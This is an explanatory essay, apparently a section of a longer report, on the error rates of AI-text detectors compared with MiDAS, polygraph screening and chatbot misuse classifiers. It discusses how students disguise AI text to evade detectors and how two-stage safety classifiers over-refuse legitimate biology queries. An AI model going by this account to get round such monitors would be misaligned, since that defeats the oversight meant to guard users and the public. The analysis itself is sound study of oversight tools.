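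Detectors that respond to the same features don't make independent mistakes. In the Stanford test, all seven detectors flagged the same 18 essays by English learners. Suppose that, among the essays one detector has flagged, a second detector also flags 94% of the AI-written ones and half of the human-written ones. The second flag then raises the probability that an essay is AI-written only from 90% to 95%.

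For a student whose style leads the first detector to flag 10% of their honest essays, one flag puts the probability of guilt at 49%. If the second detector repeats nine in ten of those mistakes, its flag raises the probability to just 50%. Failing an interview instead would multiply the odds by 6 and raise the probability from 49% to 85%, so an imperfect test of something else can be far more informative than another detector. But if the student is likely to freeze in interviews, failing one only doubles the odds, and the probability is 65%. Washington State requires 51%, so a panel that estimated the risks correctly could still find this student responsible, and it would be wrong in about a third of such cases.

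Comparing a disputed essay with the student's earlier work can also repeat a detector's mistake, since a tutor's help or a more formal style may affect both the comparison and the detector's score. The comparison is more independent of the detector if the instructor making it hasn't seen the score and reads the disputed essay alongside several others from the class.

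## What the episode teaches about imperfect AI oversight tools

An instructor who has seen a detector's score may read the essay differently. The same can happen to a benefits officer who receives a fraud alert or a security officer who sees a failed polygraph result. Universities' other problems with detectors also arise elsewhere when software flags people for suspected wrongdoing.

### Why people defer to a score

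Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, can lead people to overlook a problem because the software didn't flag it, or to act on a wrong flag. One reason is that checking takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra work or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. Instructors have a similar incentive not to check, since they can accept a detector's score in seconds but may need hours to investigate it.

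A score can also change what a reader notices. Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, asked 214 university teachers to mark the same Chinese course paper about online education. Before reading it, each teacher saw a report from an invented detector that put the AI content at either 7% or 87%. For half the teachers, the researchers also marked four conventional sentences in red and added wording that drew attention to them.

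| Detector report | Average mark out of 100 | Rating of logical structure (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| 7% AI, no highlighting | 73.3 | 4.5 |
| 7% AI, red highlighting | 71.9 | 4.4 |
| 87% AI, no highlighting | 60.6 | 3.5 |
| 87% AI, red highlighting | 51.6 | 2.9 |

Teachers who believed the report had some reason to suspect AI use, so their suspicion alone doesn't prove bias. Their ratings of logical structure are harder to defend, because every teacher read the same argument. When the report gave a score of 87%, the red highlighting also lowered the student's grade by nine marks, even though the researchers had picked the highlighted sentences themselves. A detector can therefore lower a student's grade without anyone making an accusation the student could contest.

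The size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary marking. The experiment used only one paper and two extreme scores, and just 16 of the teachers had used a detector or similar tool before. Instructors who have seen detectors make mistakes may defer to them less.

Many institutions rely on a second person to catch such mistakes. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested how well 1,339 Greek schoolteachers corrected a wrong mark. Each teacher saw a student's exercise, a list of which answers were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, when the work deserved either 8 or 2. The researchers randomly assigned teachers to be told that the suggestion came from either a human colleague or an AI grader.

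When teachers saw a suggested mark that was too low, their own marks were off from the fair mark by an average of 1.4 points if they thought the suggestion came from a colleague, and 1.6 points if they thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label made the error 22% larger. When the suggested mark was too high, the label made no significant difference. A detector's false flag resembles the low mark, since both wrongly count against the student.

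The existing mark influenced teachers more than the AI label did. Teachers left a substantial error in place even when the low mark supposedly came from a colleague, although the list made the fair mark easy to work out. Reviewers who start from an existing conclusion may therefore defer to it, whether it came from a person or a machine. A university can reduce this risk by having reviewers record their own judgment before they see the detector's score or the instructor's opinion.

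Automation bias doesn't appear in every experiment. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own work, and studies that found the bias under similar conditions had much weaker evidence of it. Expertise and responsibility may protect people from the bias. But a history lecturer isn't an expert in recognising AI text, and in Russell and colleagues' test, people who rarely used language models did little better than guessing.

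Software can also make people more willing to accuse someone. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) had 2,040 people each judge whether a stranger's written statement about weekend plans was true. The judges knew that half of the statements were lies. The researchers' algorithm classified about 67% of the statements correctly, but it labelled 47% of the true ones as lies. The table compares three of the experiment's groups, each with 510 judges.

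| Access to the algorithm | Accusations | Wrongful accusations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 58 |
| Every judge saw its prediction | 155 | 61 |
| Judges could pay 5p for its prediction | 162 | 79 |

Nearly all of the extra accusations were correct when every judge saw the prediction, but wrongful accusations rose by about a third when judges had to ask for it. Judges who asked made an accusation in 85% of the cases that the algorithm classified as lies, compared with 40% for judges who saw the prediction without asking. An instructor who pastes a suspicious essay into a detector is more like a judge who asked. The stakes in the experiment were tiny, though, and people may be more careful when an accusation could end someone's degree.

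### How adaptation lowers the value of a flag

A flag becomes weaker evidence when people who use AI learn to disguise it, even if the detector still flags honest writers at the same rate. Suppose a university receives 10,000 essays, 1,000 of them AI-generated, and its detector flags 1% of human essays, 85% of undisguised AI text and 4% of disguised AI text. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* found a rate of about 4% for one disguising tool.

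| AI users who disguise their text | Correct flags | False flags | AI essays missed | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 850 | 90 | 150 | 90% |
| Half | 445 | 90 | 555 | 83% |
| 90% | 121 | 90 | 879 | 57% |
| All | 40 | 90 | 960 | 31% |

The false positive rate is 1% in every row, so a vendor could keep advertising it truthfully while the flags became much less reliable. If 90% of AI users disguised their text, the university would also see total flags fall from 940 to 211. It might conclude that the detector had deterred most cheating, even though the same 1,000 students were still submitting AI-generated essays.

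Honest students adapt as well. TechSpot's *Students are learning to write for AI detectors, not for humans* describes an essay that a school's detector scored as 18% AI-written. The score fell to zero when the student replaced "devoid" with "without". If such changes halved the false positive rate for honest students, the share of correct flags in the 90% case would rise from 57% to 73%. But the improvement would come from students choosing words to lower their scores. TechSpot also reports that some students use generative AI defensively to avoid a flag, the behaviour many schools bought detectors to discourage.

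Not everyone adapts as soon as they learn about a detector. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) describes a small experiment in which all the writers had a chatbot, but only some were warned that detection software would check their text. The warning barely changed how much they copied from the chatbot. Students whose degrees are at risk have a stronger reason to adapt and more time to find a suitable tool.

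Detector developers can also adapt to disguising tools. Pangram caught at least 95% of the text from the disguising tool that Jabarian and Imas tried, and at that rate disguising wouldn't reduce the number of correct flags in the example. An institution therefore needs to know how well its detector handles the tools that students currently use, which a detection rate for unaltered chatbot text doesn't measure.

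### Why somebody has to count the errors

A university's records usually count a wrongful finding as confirmed misconduct, so the error looks like a success for the detector. Using successful appeals to count these errors leaves out wrongly accused students who gave up.

The university can instead test the detector on texts whose origin it knows, such as essays that students wrote under supervision and texts that staff generated with current chatbots and disguising tools. It would have to submit them in the same form as ordinary coursework. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* reports Russian-language tests in which changing only a text's formatting reversed the detector's verdict, and accuracy depended heavily on genre. A vendor's result on clean news articles may therefore not apply to lab reports that students upload as PDFs.

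The university should test the detector and version that its staff use, since Park and colleagues found that false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100% across 13 detectors at the same nominal threshold. It should also publish the results for each group of students, along with the number of essays tested, since a small test can miss a high error rate.

An audit of the software alone would miss errors made by the people using it. With volunteers' permission, a university could give a trial panel essays that the detector had wrongly flagged and count how many the panel cleared. If a detector falsely flags 1% of honest essays and the panel clears 90% of those, 0.1% of honest essays end in a wrongful finding. If the panel clears half, the figure is 0.5%. Universities that rely on human review as a safeguard need to know which figure is closer to their own.

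Audits go out of date as detectors and writing tools change. Jabarian and Imas want audit results published routinely so that institutions can reset their thresholds before abuse becomes widespread. Someone also has to be responsible for acting on the results. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026), which favours responsible use over outright bans, argues that institutions should agree on how to use detectors rather than let each instructor decide. A named person could choose the version, decide which labels count as flags, record errors and suspend the tool if errors became too common. If every instructor picks a different free detector, no audit can establish the university's error rate.

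Testing on known cases has limits. Exam essays differ from coursework, staff may disguise AI text less skilfully than students do, and measuring rare errors requires large samples. An audit is therefore better at showing that a detector is unfit for use than at proving that it is safe for every student.

### Estimating a trend and judging a person

A detector that makes too many mistakes to judge one essay can still estimate how common AI writing is. If F is the share of all texts that it flags, f its false positive rate and d its detection rate, the share that is AI-generated is

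$$b=\frac{F-f}{d-f}$$

In the example without disguised text, the detector flags 9.4% of the essays. Subtracting the expected 1% false-flag rate and dividing by 0.84 gives the correct answer, 10%. This calculation doesn't require anyone to know which 90 of the 940 flags are false, but a disciplinary panel does need to know.

Estimates of trends can also be wrong if AI users adapt to the detector. If 90% of them disguise their text and the university still assumes a detection rate of 85%, the formula puts AI use at 1.3% instead of 10%. A fall in the estimate could therefore mean less AI use or better disguises.

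Forensic scientists have long had to decide how much an imperfect match can prove about one person. Requarth compares three methods. Bite-mark analysis lacks a sound basis because there is no good evidence that everyone's teeth are unique or that bite marks in skin reproduce them accurately. Its examiners also make far too many errors. Fingerprint analysis is much better. In one of the stronger studies, FBI-affiliated examiners wrongly declared a match about one time in 1,000. DNA tests are better still, although laboratories can contaminate or mix up samples, and samples containing several people's DNA are harder to interpret.

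Requarth considers Pangram closest to fingerprint analysis. The comparison is fair for Pangram's average accuracy, while the free detectors that flag most human writing are closer to bite-mark analysis. But a second examiner can compare the same two fingerprints and explain where they differ, and nobody can check a detector's score that way.

Fingerprint evidence also goes before a court, which allows cross-examination and several levels of appeal. Requarth acknowledges that these protections are weaker in practice, because judges almost never exclude fingerprint evidence and juries almost never hear an error rate. A writer on a public platform has even less protection, because a reader can post a screenshot of a detector's score without any hearing.

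The risk of a false match also depends on the number of comparisons. If police compare a print with that of one person they already suspect, a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 is a small risk. If a university scans 150,000 honest papers at the same rate, it gets 150 false flags. Such a flag can be a reasonable basis for seeking other evidence, as long as the inquiry itself doesn't harm the student. Australian Catholic University withheld results for months, which harmed even students whose cases were dismissed.

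### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

Michigan's experience shows how many people wrong flags can harm when they automatically become verdicts. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the state's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to find fraudulent benefit claims. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) explains that the agency was under financial pressure after the 2008 recession, and that an audit had found it might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments.

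Some errors arose because employers reported wages by the quarter and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency spread them evenly over all the weeks. If someone earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a quarter, lost the job and then claimed benefits, averaging would make it look as if they had earned about $460 every week, including the weeks covered by the claim. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of the first 6,872 reversals in one batch of cases to this practice.

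The state later reviewed every fraud finding from the period that had not gone to appeal. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

| How the agency handled the case | Fraud findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

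Carr gives an error rate of 93%, but Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that this figure came from an earlier review of only some of the cases. In the full review, the agency reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70%. A reversal didn't always mean the claimant had been entitled to the money. In most of these cases, people had received too much but had not intended to commit fraud.

Investigators seem to have prevented many errors, although the cases they received may have differed from the rest. Still, the agency reversed 44% of the findings they had handled. Automation bias could be one reason, but investigators who relied on the same averaged wages as the software would have repeated its mistake even without deferring to it. A human reviewer needs the freedom to disagree with the software and better information than it had.

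Appeals had resolved only 4,955 cases, about 7% of all fraud findings. Without the review, the other 44,000 mistaken findings would have stood, and the agency would have counted them as detected fraud. Meanwhile, people lost homes and had their wages seized, and some went bankrupt. The agency stopped deciding fraud cases automatically in August 2015, but a court did not give final approval to a $20 million settlement until January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

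MiDAS was far less accurate than the best AI-text detectors, and it issued findings by itself, which a detector can do only if an institution lets it. Michigan's staff could also check old findings against employers' wage records, whereas a university that reopens an essay case may have only the essay and the original score to consult.

### Polygraph screening

A polygraph records bodily signs such as heart rate while a person answers questions, and an examiner uses them to judge whether the person is lying. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a report from the US National Research Council, considered whether the Department of Energy should use polygraphs to look for spies among its employees. Its example was a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 that included 10 spies, and it assumed a more accurate test than the evidence supported.

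| Threshold | Spies caught | Spies missed | Loyal employees who fail | Share of failures that are spies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Set to limit false alarms | 2 | 8 | 39 | 4.9% |

The stricter threshold classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but it misses most of the spies, and about 95% of the employees who fail are loyal. The National Research Council concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough to rely on for this purpose. It advised any agency that used them to treat a failed test only as a reason for a detailed investigation, never as a basis for action against an employee. In October 2006 the department stopped giving screening tests unless it had a specific cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

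The polygraph's problem was mostly that spies are rare. In the essay example, one text in ten is AI-generated, compared with one spy in a thousand employees. If only one essay in a thousand were AI-generated, only 8% of the flags from a detector with a detection rate of 85% and a false positive rate of 1% would be correct. With the same detection rate and Pangram's claimed false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, 89% would be correct. The polygraph result is therefore a strong argument against using a mediocre detector where misconduct is rare, but a weaker one against the most accurate detectors.

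Detectors resemble polygraphs more closely in the quality of the evidence behind them. The National Research Council analysed 57 polygraph studies, all of specific incidents, usually mock crimes. It expected polygraphs to do worse when employers asked a whole workforce general questions. The evidence on detectors is also far better for prepared test texts than for everyday use.

The report also compared the polygraph with medical screening. Doctors can use an imperfect test on many people when a more accurate one is available to check the positive results, but the polygraph had no such follow-up test. Universities can check a detector's results against version histories and interviews, which are better than nothing but can also mislead.

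The National Research Council thought that polygraphs might still deter spies and prompt confessions because people believed in them. But the same belief can make officials too ready to trust a result and too relaxed about other security measures. Similarly, if a detector's reputation frightens some students into honesty, a university may postpone secure assessments while most AI-generated essays pass unnoticed.

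### Misuse classifiers on chatbot traffic

AI companies run misuse classifiers on conversations with their chatbots. These tools flag dangerous requests, such as help with a biological weapon, and can block the answer. Like AI-text detectors, they scan huge numbers of mostly innocent texts for a small number of violations.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a two-stage system. A classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and sends anything suspicious to a more accurate one. The first stage can produce many false positives without much harm because its flag leads only to another check. United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent* reports that the first stage flags about 5.5% of exchanges and that the final false positive rate is 0.05%, down from 0.38% in an earlier system. At those rates, about 55,000 of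 every million exchanges go to the second stage, and about 500 end in a refusal.

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, the technical paper on this system, calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on production traffic, which means it counts every refusal, including correct ones. If nearly all requests are harmless, this rate is close to the false positive rate, but it doesn't show what share of refusals is correct. Suppose one request in 100,000 is dangerous and the classifier catches them all. Out of a million requests, it would refuse 500, and 10 of those refusals, or 2%, would be correct. A company might reasonably accept that rate, but a disciplinary panel could never accept accusations that were correct only 2% of the time.

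The difference lies in what each mistake costs. If a wrongful action costs c_F and a missed violation costs c_M, acting is worthwhile when the probability of a violation exceeds

$$\frac{c_F}{c_F+c_M}$$

A university that considers a wrongful punishment ten times as bad as a missed offence should punish a student only if the probability of guilt is above 91%. If a company considers a missed weapons request 10,000 times as bad as an unnecessary refusal, it should refuse any request with more than a 0.01% probability of being a weapons request.

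Anthropic made this kind of choice when it released its model Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, it blocked almost all biology queries and expected many false positives, because misuse could be catastrophic. The 0.05% figure therefore doesn't describe a biologist's experience with Fable 5. False flags fall mostly on people who ask about sensitive subjects for legitimate reasons, just as a detector's errors can fall mostly on people with a particular writing style.

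When Anthropic's safeguards flag a biologist's query, the biologist usually still gets an answer. Anthropic says that most blocked queries may instead go to its next-most-capable model, that users are meant to see the switch, and that it is working to reduce false positives. The user loses time and some quality, but doesn't have to prove innocence. By contrast, a student flagged by a university can receive a zero or a misconduct record.

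A company can also audit its classifier's decisions more directly than a university can audit a detector's. A reviewer can read a flagged conversation and see whether it contains dangerous instructions, although the user's purpose may remain unclear. But a university reviewer can't establish who wrote a flagged essay just by reading it.

The comparison is closer if a company uses the same flags to close accounts or report people to the authorities. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, someone with 2,000 ordinary exchanges would get about one refusal on average. That is a minor annoyance if another model answers the question, but the error rate would be far too high if each refusal were treated as proof of wrongdoing.
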